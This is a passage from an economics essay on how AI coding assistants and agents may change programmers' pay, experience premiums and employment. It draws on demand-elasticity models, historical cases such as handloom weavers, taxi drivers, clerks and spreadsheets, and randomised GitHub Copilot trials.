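Ide and Talamàs point out that the studies in which novices gained most tested AI as an assistant, and that the results may not carry over to AI that works alone. They expect most real uses to fall between the two. Coding agents work more independently than earlier tools, which suggested the next few lines of code, so on this account the pay advantage of experienced programmers could shrink with the earlier tools and grow with agents.

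The hiring evidence doesn't fit that sequence well. Ide and Talamàs classify GitHub Copilot as an assistant, which should have helped beginners, yet Raymond and Dillon found that firms adopting it hired fewer junior engineers. Ide and Talamàs's model may leave out part of what an assistant does. Seniors in the model only answer questions, but a real senior with a good assistant can also do some of the juniors' tasks.

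The model also has no unemployment, because there is always another problem worth solving. In an extension, Ide and Talamàs let computing power outgrow the supply of such problems, and everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. The effect on employment therefore depends heavily on how much more work there is to do.

### How much more software people buy

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes the number of workers an industry needs as

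L = D(p)/A,

where D(p) is the amount that buyers want at price p and A is output per worker. If competition passes savings on to buyers and wages don't change, doubling A halves the price. Whether the industry then needs more workers or fewer depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose firms buy 1,000 custom applications a year at $100,000 each, and all the money goes to programmers. AI doubles what a programmer can produce, so the price falls to $50,000.

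- With an elasticity of 1.5, firms buy about 2,830 applications and spend $141 million on programmers instead of $100 million. At unchanged salaries that pays for 41% more programmers.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 1,410 and spend $71 million, which pays for 29% fewer.

If some of the money goes to AI companies, programmers do worse in both cases. With an elasticity of 1.5, their total pay falls if they keep less than 71% of the spending. They also do worse if non-specialists write much of the additional software.

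An industry's elasticity can change over time. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more workers. Bessen argues that when cloth was expensive, there were many uses for which people couldn't afford it. Once it was cheap enough for most of those uses, further price cuts brought few new sales, and jobs disappeared.

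Nobody knows how far along that path software is. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) says cheaper development should make it worth building applications for one person or a temporary need, but leaves open how large the effect will be. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that most demand for professional work was already being met, in which case fewer people would do the same work using AI. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, think a large rise in demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

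Early app store figures are discouraging. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total usage. According to MIT Sloan, they think many of the additional apps have few or no users. But app stores are a poor guide to custom business software. Crane and Soto calculate that about 40% of US coders work in computer systems design, which does a lot of contract work for other firms.

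The experience premium depends partly on which part of the work gets cheaper. Suppose half of the original $100,000 paid for coding and half for design and review. If AI doubles the speed of coding only, the price falls to $75,000.

| Price elasticity of demand | Applications bought | Hours of coding | Hours of design and review | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +54% | −23% | +54% | +15% |
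| 0.5 | +15% | −42% | +15% | −13% |

Every application still needs the same amount of design and review, so the total hours spent on them rise in both cases. If juniors do most of the coding and seniors do most of the design and review, demand shifts towards seniors even when firms need fewer programmers overall. The experience premium could therefore grow while the occupation premium shrinks.

### If AI also has good judgment

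These gains for seniors depend on AI remaining worse than they are at reviewing, designing and deciding. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* why partial automation can raise pay when a job's tasks depend on one another. In their model, the value of the work is the product of the qualities of its tasks. A programmer who splits her day between coding and checking might do each at a quality of 0.5, so the work is worth 0.25. If an AI takes over the coding at a quality of 0.4, worse than hers, she can spend the whole day checking and do it at a quality of 1. The work is then worth 0.4, and her time is worth more than before.

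Judgment stops becoming more valuable once AI can do the checking too. An essay on Alex Imas's Substack, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that an employer gains most from automating the last task left in a job, because only then can it stop paying the salary. As AI gets better at everything else, employers gain more from automating the judgment that remains.

Pay can start falling well before that point. In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and better AI lowers total pay if it improves in the kind where people are still stronger. Suppose the two kinds are coding and judgment, and engineers can handle 50% of the coding difficulties that arise and 90% of the judgment calls, while AI can handle 90% of the coding difficulties. A solution is again worth $100,000, and helping an AI takes half as long as a task.

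If AI can handle 90% of the coding but only 20% of the judgment calls, an engineer supervising it earns about $154,000. AI can finish just 18% of problems alone, so it is cheap to rent, and the engineer keeps most of the value of what they do together. If its coding improved to 95%, she would earn $164,000. But if its judgment improves to 60% instead, her pay drops to $117,000. She can supervise more AIs, but each costs three times as much to rent, and more of the problems they pass to her are ones she can't solve either. When AI's judgment matches hers at 90%, she earns $59,000. Beyond that, her pay recovers slightly, reaching $65,000 when AI's judgment is perfect.

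Everyone has the same knowledge in this example, so it describes programmers' pay as a whole. For the three programmers in the first model, with an elasticity of 0.5, two units of codified knowledge from AI raised the experience premium from 100% to 150%. If AI also adds two units of practice-based knowledge, the premium falls to 40%. METR rated the newest models as borderline at designing AI evaluations, so this is more than a theoretical possibility.

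## What earlier technologies did to skilled workers' pay

The models can't show which programming tasks AI will take over, how easily other people will enter the occupation, or how much more software buyers will want. Earlier technologies provide some evidence, because researchers can follow pay and employment in a few occupations for decades after the machines arrived.

### Weavers and the power loom

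The handloom weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain are the standard example of a craft ruined by a machine. They wove cotton cloth at home or in small workshops, and mechanized spinning at first helped them by supplying far more yarn to weave. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, put a handloom weaver's weekly pay in 1806 at 240 old pence, about twice the 121 pence that a cotton factory worker earned. By 1820 weavers earned 99 pence and factory workers 124.

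Weavers went from earning nearly 100% more than factory workers to earning 20% less. (MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) gives the later gap as 25%, which is how much more factory workers earned than weavers.) A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

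| | Handloom weavers' weekly pay | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 pence | 184,000 | almost none |
| 1820 | 99 pence | 240,000 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 75 pence | 200,000–250,000 | 100,000 or more |

The power loom can't explain all of the fall in weavers' pay, because much of it came before power looms were common. Bolton weavers' rates for muslin, a light cotton cloth, were already dropping soon after 1800, when nearly all weaving was still done by hand. Acemoglu and Johnson's averages for the whole cotton industry imply that handloom weavers earned roughly 165 pence in 1815, so about half of the fall from 1806 to 1820 had happened by then. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813.

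A better explanation for the early fall is that too many people took up weaving. It was easy to learn, needed little equipment and could be done at home. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820 and kept rising while pay fell, as one would expect if newcomers were driving pay down. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the weavers as skilled artisans in one passage and say in another that the trade generally needed little skill. If the second description is right, weavers earned twice a factory worker's pay mainly because the yarn boom had made them scarce. Part of programmers' pay may also reflect a long shortage rather than the difficulty of the work, and that part could disappear even if AI never matched a good engineer.

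The power loom lowered handloom weavers' pay later. In the first decade of the nineteenth century it was hardly faster than a handloom, but by the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast. Weavers' pay fell by another quarter between 1820 and 1830. Many stayed in the trade, partly because some disliked factory discipline and partly because there were few other jobs to move to. Cotton factories added about 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, while handloom weaving added 56,000.

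### What the factory weavers earned

Power looms raised and lowered the threads, threw the shuttle and wound up the finished cloth. People still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and catch faults before they spoiled the cloth. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, used the payroll records of a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, to measure how much skill this took. A new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, and needed six months or more to become fully productive. When the Lowell mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two in 1842, the mills had to slow the machines by about 15%, and took about a year and a half to get back to the old speed.

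Between 1835 and 1855, output at this mill rose from about 7 yards of cloth per weaver-hour to 13. The mill used the same looms throughout, with minor changes, and Bessen attributes most of the gain to what weavers learned on the job. Their hourly pay rose by only 9.6% over the same period.

Bessen (2015) reports that factory wages stagnated for decades, then rose sharply once technical skills and training became standardised. When every employer uses a technology differently, what a worker learns at one firm is worth little to another, so other firms don't compete to hire workers with that knowledge. In the late nineteenth century, weavers' wages also rose sharply compared with other workers'. Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, reports that mechanisation removed some of the weavers' skills but raised the return to those that remained. Tetsuji Okazaki, an economist at the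 University of Tokyo, found a similar division of work in Japanese silk weaving in the early twentieth century, where power looms took over the routine tasks and left weavers with the irregular ones.

None of this helped the British handloom weavers. The higher pay eventually went to factory workers two or three generations later, most of whom did a job that had barely existed in 1806. An occupation's pay can therefore recover without benefiting the workers whose pay originally fell.

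### Taxi drivers, navigation and licences

Phone navigation eroded the advantage of London's cab drivers. But ride-hailing companies such as Uber arrived within a few years of cheap satellite navigation and got around the rules that limited the number of taxis, so either change could explain a fall in taxi drivers' pay.

New York's history helps to separate the effect of satellite navigation from the effect of new competition. The city capped the number of yellow cabs at a little over 13,000 and required each to have a medallion, a permit that owners could sell. Satellite navigation became cheap and common in the late 2000s, yet the price of a medallion kept climbing and passed $1 million around 2013. It collapsed after Uber and its competitors had put tens of thousands of cars on the streets without medallions. The medallion price measured the value of restricted entry, so its collapse is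 poor evidence of what navigation skill had been worth. The loss also fell largely on owners and lenders, because many drivers only leased their cabs.

Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared taxi drivers' earnings in American cities that Uber had just entered with earnings in cities it had not yet reached (*Drivers of Disruption?*, 2018). Hourly earnings fell by about 10% after Uber arrived, but the number of taxi drivers did not fall. Drivers in all of these cities could already buy satellite navigation, so the 10% mostly reflects new competition. Navigation still contributed to the fall, because many of Uber's drivers could not have found their way without it.

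*AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kyogo Kanazawa and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of a tool on skill. It examines taxi drivers in Yokohama who used an AI system that suggested routes where customers were likely to be waiting, while the licensing rules stayed the same. Only the less skilled drivers became more productive, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and the more skilled drivers by about 14%. Most of the gap remained, and the result concerns productivity rather than pay.

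American programmers don't need a licence, so there is no legal cap for AI tools to get around. The taxi case therefore probably overstates the effect of a similar tool on programmers' pay, at least where the cap, rather than the skill required, kept people out of taxi driving. But no law would slow newcomers to programming once they could do the work.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that computers changed heavily, with opposite results.

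| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks stopped recording transactions and reconciling bank statements by hand, and were left mostly with problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks stopped checking goods against specifications, compiling inventories and computing prices, and were left mostly with counting, weighing and stocking. In Autor and Thompson's model, this makes accounting clerk jobs harder to enter and inventory clerk jobs easier to enter.

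Relative to the average worker, inventory clerks lost more than accounting clerks gained. Average real pay across all US occupations rose by roughly a quarter over the period, so the accounting clerks' 39% rise left their pay only about 10% higher than if it had grown at the average rate. The inventory clerks' 13% fall left theirs about 30% lower. Employers' total spending on each group, roughly estimated by multiplying jobs by hourly pay, was slightly lower in 2018 than in 1980 for accounting clerks but more than doubled for inventory clerks.

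Easier entry alone can't explain that last number. Employers must also have wanted much more inventory work, perhaps because warehouses and large retail chains were growing. If demand had stayed flat, the same fall in required skill would probably have cut inventory clerks' pay further and created far fewer jobs.

### A test across 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson repeated the comparison for 303 occupations, covering nearly all US civilian employment, because two occupations prove little. To avoid relying on anyone's opinion of the work, they based their measure of expertise on vocabulary. Specialists use rare words that belong to one subject. For example, a reader who sees "elasticity" can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and fiction, so it counts as less specialised.

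They scored words using a guide to how often each appears in some 60,000 samples of school and college reading, then averaged the scores for each task and occupation. To see how jobs had changed, they compared the government's task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They used an AI model to represent the meaning of each description as a list of numbers, so they could match tasks even when the wording differed. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for instance, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computer systems.

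Pay changed as the model predicted, rising where occupations lost their simpler tasks and falling where they lost their more expert ones. An increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with an 18% rise in pay relative to other occupations. But an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation also went with about 5% fewer jobs. Where occupations gained tasks, 10% more tasks went with 3.3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. If programmers take on new work, such as supervising agents, that could matter as much as the work they lose.

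The 18% figure makes the actual changes sound larger than they were. Clerical jobs had the biggest average rise in expertise of the twelve broad groups, about an eighth of a standard deviation over the whole period, which predicts roughly 2% more pay. The pattern exists, but changes in expertise alone account for only about 3.5% of the differences in pay growth between occupations, so they predict a job's pay growth poorly.

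These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977, and used this to predict later pay and employment. Pay again rose where the calculation predicted more expertise and fell where it predicted less. The employment result appeared only after they excluded four occupations that had nearly vanished, including telephone operators and some textile machine operators. Excluding them is defensible because the model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines don't do, but it leaves out the kind of case a worried programmer would ask about.

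Vocabulary is also an imperfect guide to skill. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much, and among management occupations, those with higher scores tended to pay less. The measure tends to understate the skill in technical work described in ordinary words such as "analyze", "test" and "develop", as programming often is. Autor and Thompson could not tell with any confidence how much of the change in pay came from paying the same people differently and how much from a composition effect. They call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive". It compares whole occupations, so it bears on the occupation premium, not the experience premium.

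### Computers and the college premium

The growth of the education premium is the best-documented case of technology appearing to favour skilled workers. By a common measure, American college graduates earned a little under 50% more than high-school graduates in 1979 and about 95% more by the early 2010s. Most of the increase came before 2000, and the premium has changed little since about 2010.

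Katz and Murphy's 1992 study, which covers 1963 to 1987, explained the first part of this with the relative-wage equation, using graduates and high-school workers as the two groups. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 1.4 and a steady rise in demand for graduates. In rough form,

yearly change in graduates' relative pay = 3.3% − 0.71 × yearly growth in their relative numbers.

In the 1970s the number of graduates relative to other workers grew by about 5% a year. At that rate, the equation gives a slight fall in graduates' relative pay, and their premium did fall. In the 1980s growth slowed to about 2.5% a year, for which the equation gives a 1.5% annual rise in relative pay. Over ten years, that would raise a premium of 48% to about 72%, close to what happened. Demand for graduates rose at the same pace in both decades, so the difference in outcomes came from the slower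 growth in supply.

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz extended the argument to most of the twentieth century in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). Technology kept raising demand for educated workers, and their pay premium fell when schools and colleges produced them faster than demand grew. The premium fell substantially between 1915 and 1950, then climbed back to roughly its 1915 level after 1980, when the growth in schooling slowed. But new technology does not always favour skilled workers. Katz and Margo describe demand for skilled labour as growing much faster than demand for unskilled labour in every decade of the twentieth century except possibly the 1940s, and they contrast this with the conventional view of nineteenth-century manufacturing, in which machines and unskilled workers replaced skilled artisans.

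Even the best-known equation in this field, based on data up to 1987, forecast the 1990s badly. Graduates' relative numbers grew by about 2% a year in that decade, and the equation predicted that their relative pay would rise by almost 1.9% a year. It rose by about a third of that. Autor, Goldin and Katz concluded in a 2020 paper that growth in demand for graduates had slowed. That may be right, but nobody could have predicted the slowdown from the earlier data.

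There is less evidence about what computers did to the experience premium. Bessen found that in occupations that used computers heavily, pay rose faster for experienced workers than for new hires between 1982 and 2012. His example of graphic designers suggests that employers were not always paying for years of work. Designers had to teach themselves web design and then mobile design, because most schools still taught print. The best-paid tenth pulled far ahead, while the median designer, who still worked mainly in print, saw almost no rise in pay in thirty years. A designer with two decades of print experience could easily have been among those whose pay barely rose. If coding agents keep changing how programmers work, the gap between the best-paid and the typical programmer could grow without much increase in the experience premium.

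### What decided these cases, and why they can't settle a forecast

Easy entry hurt pay the most. Thousands of families could take up weaving, and anyone with a car and a phone could drive for Uber. Inventory work no longer required much specialised knowledge. Accounting clerks were better protected because the work that remained was hard to learn. Graduates were protected because a degree takes years and colleges expanded too slowly to keep up with demand. That kind of protection is temporary, and it might be weak in programming if a non-specialist can learn to use a coding agent in weeks.

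Growing demand protected jobs more reliably than pay. Inventory clerks, and taxi drivers after Uber arrived, kept their jobs but earned less, as did handloom weavers for a generation. The huge growth in cloth sales eventually helped protect both jobs and pay for factory weavers.

A technology's apparent effect on workers also depends on the period examined. Bessen uses bank tellers to show that automation doesn't necessarily destroy jobs. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in a typical urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but banks opened 43% more urban branches, which nearly made up the difference. That was a fair reading in 2015, but the number of tellers has since fallen substantially as customers have moved to banking on their phones. The weavers' case likewise looks like a success in 1800, a disaster in 1830 and, for the factory workers who replaced them, a success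 again by 1900.

People also choose cases because the outcome was dramatic. Handloom weavers are famous because their pay collapsed, and bank tellers because their jobs lasted so long when people expected them to disappear. Someone could cite accounting clerks to argue that programmers' pay will hold up, or inventory clerks to argue the opposite, even though both groups worked with the same computers over the same forty years. Choosing between them requires knowing which part of programming AI will take over, which is still in dispute.

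These precedents are also hard to apply to coding agents, which have been gaining new tasks within months. A power loom or a cash machine took over a fairly stable set of tasks, and workers and employers had years to find out what was left. A programmer who is in the accounting clerk's position this year, having lost the routine work but kept the harder work, could be in the inventory clerk's position a few years later.

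## Earlier attempts to make software without programmers

Since the 1950s, companies have sold tools for writing software without programmers. Each made some part of programming easier, and several let people who weren't professional programmers write useful programs, but the number of professionals kept growing.

### FORTRAN and COBOL

The earliest plans for electronic computers treated writing code as clerical work. In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, who wrote the main textbooks on programming, wanted a scientist to design the method and a "coder" to turn it into machine instructions. The coders were low-status and almost always women. Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, describes how this division broke down in practice. Coders often had to return to the mathematics to finish the code, and had to know the machine well enough to tell a programming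 mistake from a hardware fault. *The Myth of the Coder* adds that a 1960 salary report listed no separate job of coder, and that every grade of programmer in it did both design and coding.

FORTRAN and COBOL, which appeared in the late 1950s, automated much of the work of translating programs into machine instructions. Until then, programmers had to fit programs into tiny memories and sometimes choose where on a rotating drum to store an instruction so that it came round at the right moment. FORTRAN accepted something close to ordinary mathematical notation, and COBOL used English-like words for handling business records. People called this "automatic programming", and Ensmenger writes that the original aim was to do without skilled programmers altogether.

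FORTRAN did bring in people who weren't programmers. Engineers and scientists already knew the notation, so they could program casually, according to *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), a report by the market research firm INPUT. COBOL's advocates hoped that managers would read and perhaps write it, but INPUT says that executives couldn't follow COBOL programs and that programmers had trouble reading each other's.

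By 1967 the United States had at least 100,000 programmers and, by industry estimates, an immediate need for 50,000 more. *Fortune* called programming probably the country's highest-paid technological occupation. Ensmenger attributes this to the new languages removing tedious work and leaving programmers more time for design and analysis. The industry analyst Willis Ware estimated in 1965 that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of a project's hours. If so, even instant coding could have saved at most half the labour.

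But computers were also getting much cheaper, and companies wanted larger programs to run on them. Programmers' pay might have risen even faster without COBOL. High pay in the 1960s also does not imply a high experience premium, because employers believed that programming ability was innate. By 1962, an estimated 80% of businesses gave applicants an aptitude test. A widely cited study with only twelve participants found that an excellent programmer's code was 26 times as efficient as an average colleague's.

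### Fourth-generation languages

A user of a fourth-generation language could ask for all customers who owed more than $1,000, sorted by region, and leave the system to work out the steps. A COBOL programmer had to spell out how to open the file, read each record and compare the amounts. Martin predicted in *Application development without programmers* (1982) that such languages would change the jobs of everyone from the data-processing manager to the junior programmer, and that many of them would resist.

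The main users turned out to be analysts who already did some programming. INPUT also mentions clerical, accounting and administrative staff, who used the languages for reports and queries. Most professional programmers thought the languages were inadequate for anything else.

INPUT's cost figures suggest why the savings were limited. Coding and testing made up about 15% of what a system cost over its lifetime. Vendors usually said that the new languages cut development time to a fifth, which would save

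15% × 4/5 = 12%

of the total. Maintenance was about 60%, and INPUT thought the languages did little to reduce it.

The penalty for using them for the wrong job could be far more than 12%. In 1985 New Jersey had a new $6.5 million vehicle registration system, which a consulting firm had built with a fourth-generation language to save time on coding and testing. The design called for 1,000 terminals, but the system foundered at 200. Responses that should have taken three to five seconds took over five minutes, and the state police had to stop citing drivers for being unregistered. The language's vendor said it had warned the consultants not to use the language for this system. INPUT suspected that the database design was more to blame for the slow responses than the language. Either way, professionals made these decisions, so the failure is weak evidence about what office staff could have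 built.

None of this stopped computer employment from growing. Beckhusen (2016), in *Occupations in Information Technology*, a US Census Bureau report, gives these totals:

| | US computer workers | Share of labour force | Growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 450,000 | 0.6% | |
| 1980 | 781,000 | 0.8% | 74% |
| 1990 | 1.5 million | 1.2% | about 90% |
| 2000 | 3.4 million | 2.5% | about 125% |
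| 2014 | 4.6 million | 2.9% | about 35% |

The totals include support staff and managers, and software developers made up only a quarter of the 2014 total. Still, the totals grew faster in the 1980s, when fourth-generation languages and spreadsheets spread, than in the 1970s.

Pay also held up. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, estimate that STEM occupations (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) paid graduates around 24% more than other occupations did, and that this premium changed very little between 1974 and 2019. STEM workers are a much broader group than programmers, but a collapse in programmers' pay would probably have reduced the premium.

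### Spreadsheets and low-code tools

Spreadsheets did far more than COBOL or the fourth-generation languages to spread programming beyond programmers. An accountant who wanted a budget model could type formulas into cells, and the spreadsheet recalculated everything when a number changed. She no longer had to write a procedure or wait for the data-processing department.

Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) estimated that 90 million Americans would use computers at work by 2012. Over 55 million would use spreadsheets or databases, and so might write formulas or queries, while over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers. Official projections had fewer than 3 million professional programmers. So people who programmed at work without being professionals outnumbered the professionals by at least four to one, or by as much as eighteen to one if every spreadsheet and database user counts.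 (An older and often repeated figure, Barry Boehm's prediction of 55 million "end-user programmers" by 2005, is less useful. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* found that it really counted people who used computers in businesses.)

These millions don't seem to have taken much work from professionals. Burnett and Scaffidi, in *End-User Development*, point out that what accountants, teachers or insurance adjusters need from software can change monthly or even daily. Professional developers are too slow to keep up and know too little about the work. Without spreadsheets, much of this software would probably not have existed.

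Many of the spreadsheets contained errors. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using, and the auditors had found errors in nearly nine out of ten. Studies typically found errors in 1% to 5% of formulas. Even at 1%, a sheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, if errors occur independently. Panko noted that professional programmers make mistakes at similar rates in code they have just written. But software teams then test and review their code, and spreadsheet users seldom did the same.

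Most of these errors probably did little harm, but people came to rely on some spreadsheets for important work. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades whose risk it had measured partly with spreadsheets. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller.

Low-code tools such as Microsoft's Power Apps spread in the 2010s. They let staff build simple apps, such as one for approving expenses, by arranging ready-made forms and steps on a screen, so staff needed less knowledge of programming languages. Professional developers also used these tools for routine work. The number of software developers rose from about 1.1 million in 2014 (Beckhusen) to 1.7 million in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics), though the two surveys are not strictly comparable. Developers' median pay was about $100,000 in 2015, which is close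 to the 2025 median after adjusting for inflation. Demand for software was booming for much of this period, so the effect of low-code tools on pay is hard to separate from the effect of rising demand.

### The deskilling debate

Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers split skilled jobs into planning, which a few people do, and execution, which cheaper workers can do, and that this lowers wages and gives managers more control. The labour historian Philip Kraft applied the argument to programming in 1977. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *A book review*, quotes Kraft as saying that managers had used advances in computing to "de-skill" programmers and so make more software with fewer expensive workers.

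Kraft was right that many managers wanted to rely less on skilled programmers. At a NATO conference in 1968, Douglas McIlroy called for mass-produced software components and compared programmers to crofters (small tenant farmers). IBM advertised its PL/1 language with "Susie Meyer", a young woman with no programming experience who could supposedly handle both commercial and scientific applications. Ensmenger agrees that the inventors of many management methods openly hoped to need fewer programmers, or less skilled ones.

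But the plan mostly failed. Ensmenger describes how programming began as low-status clerical work and became one of the best-paid white-collar jobs, while programmers kept control over much of how they worked. His evidence is mainly about the 1950s and 1960s, and more about status than wages, so it can't refute Kraft's claims about the 1970s by itself. The later employment and pay figures are better evidence against those claims.

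In a history of software generations, Clarke says that languages such as COBOL required less skill from programmers than older languages did, and that software quality improved even as applications became more difficult. This helps explain how individual tasks could become simpler without the job becoming unskilled.

If Kraft had been right, employers would probably also have created many low-paid jobs for people who only write code. Instead, the closest official category, "computer programmers", has shrunk. Beckhusen's percentages imply that there were about 450,000 in 2014, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 in 2024. These figures again come from different surveys, so the exact fall is uncertain. Some of the work may have moved to lower-paid programmers abroad, which would support Kraft's argument. In 2003, Ensmenger was already mentioning worries about programming jobs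 going to India and Pakistan.

### How much was experience worth before AI?

Each new tool also made some of what experienced programmers knew less useful. Deming and Noray measured this with job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been either absent in 2007 or at most a twentieth as common. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in law and education. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements in computing and mathematics had asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash.

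In computing and engineering, about 41% of job advertisements required a new skill, whether they were for beginners or for people with twelve years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs requiring at least four years' experience.

Deming and Noray's model treats pay as a race between learning and obsolescence. In year t of a career, pay is proportional to

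(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t−1),

where H is what the worker learned in school, a is what she learns each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose H is 10 and a is 1. If 2% of tasks change each year, her pay rises by 63% over ten years. If 5% change, it rises by only 20%, although she learns just as much.

Actual pay follows this pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. Deming (2020), in *Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"*, gives average annual pay by age for 2009–2017, in 2016 dollars:

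| Degree subject | Age 25 | Age 50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | $56,028 | $115,896 | 107% |
| Business | $46,076 | $96,823 | 110% |
| Social sciences | $43,348 | $108,742 | 151% |
| Life and physical sciences | $37,148 | $119,021 | 220% |

(Many life and physical science graduates go on to graduate school, which accounts for part of their steep rise.)

The 107% does not measure programmers' experience premium, because it includes engineers and many graduates who had left technical work by 50. The share in computer or engineering jobs fell from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, and nearly all of that drop came from moves into management outside technical fields, so some of the extra pay at 50 is managers' pay. For graduates in computing or engineering jobs without a degree in either subject, the pay advantage over other graduates fell from nearly 40%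 to 20% within a decade.

Looking only at those who stayed would create the opposite problem, a composition effect. If the most able people leave, the average pay of those who remain understates what experience was worth to any one person. People with high aptitude-test scores were more likely than others to start in STEM jobs, but most of that difference had disappeared by their mid-thirties. Programmers' experience premium before AI was therefore probably substantial, but well below what the 107% figure suggests.

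The 1980s offer the closest test of how a sudden change in tools affects the pay advantage of experience. Deming and Noray compared STEM workers aged 23–26 with those aged 27–50, after allowing for the usual effects of age. The younger group had almost no extra pay advantage in 1974–78. Its advantage rose to 18% in 1979–83 and 24% in 1983–88, when personal computers arrived and job requirements changed fastest, then fell to 8% by 1994–98. The last comparable change in tools therefore seems to have narrowed the pay gap between young and experienced technical workers for about a decade.

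AI could do the same by making current skills obsolete. It could also do the opposite, because a senior programmer has less to relearn if her agent can already use the latest framework. In the example above, if the share of tasks that change each year fell from 5% to 2%, ten years of experience would add more than three times as much to her pay.

### What coding agents change

It is reasonable to doubt the next prediction after so many have failed, but there were only a handful of these tools, and they all spread while computers were rapidly getting cheaper and businesses kept finding new uses for them. The resulting growth in demand for programming could have hidden a good deal of work lost to the tools.

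The earlier tools also did not reduce most of the cost of software. Coding agents can work on existing code, so they could also reduce maintenance costs. If an agent cut coding and testing costs by four-fifths, the cut promised for fourth-generation languages, and halved maintenance costs, INPUT's cost shares imply a total saving of 42%, compared with 12% without the maintenance cut.

Earlier tools needed exact instructions, which is their biggest difference from AI coding agents. A query for "inactive customers" works only if someone has decided whether that means no orders for six months or for a year, and how to treat customers who returned everything they bought. People who couldn't state such rules precisely could do little with COBOL and eventually ran into trouble with spreadsheets. A coding agent will accept the vague request, choose a definition and produce a working program.

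The definition of an inactive customer may be wrong, though. In *The Last Solo Programmers*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Carlos Baquero argues that AI-written code often doesn't quite match the intended task, and that only a programmer can detect and fix this. His claim is too strong in this example, since a sales manager may be better than a programmer at spotting a bad definition. She is less likely to notice that the program counts a customer twice when two branches hold separate records, and the list will look normal to her.

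## Experiments that compare novices and experts

Researchers can use randomised trials to test whether AI tools help beginners more than experts. They choose at random who can use a tool, then compare what people produce with and without it. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average. Most trials so far have compared professional programmers with one another and used tools that are now out of date.

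### Early assistants helped newer staff more

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials that companies ran in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave GitHub Copilot to a random group of developers weeks or months before giving it to the rest. At the time, Copilot was an autocomplete tool, not a coding agent.

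The researchers counted pull requests, finished pieces of work that programmers submit for colleagues to review. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the weekly number by about 26%. Developers' output varies a lot from week to week, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

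Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Cui and colleagues split its developers at the median time spent at the company, which was somewhere between two and four years, and separately into junior and senior grades. The table gives the estimated effect of Copilot use on pull requests, commits (smaller saved changes) and builds (attempts to compile the code).

| | Shorter time at Microsoft | Longer time at Microsoft | Junior grade | Senior grade |
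|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +39% | +13% | +40% | +7% |
| Commits | +27% | +8% | +21% | +16% |
| Builds | +35% | +9% | +29% | +13% |

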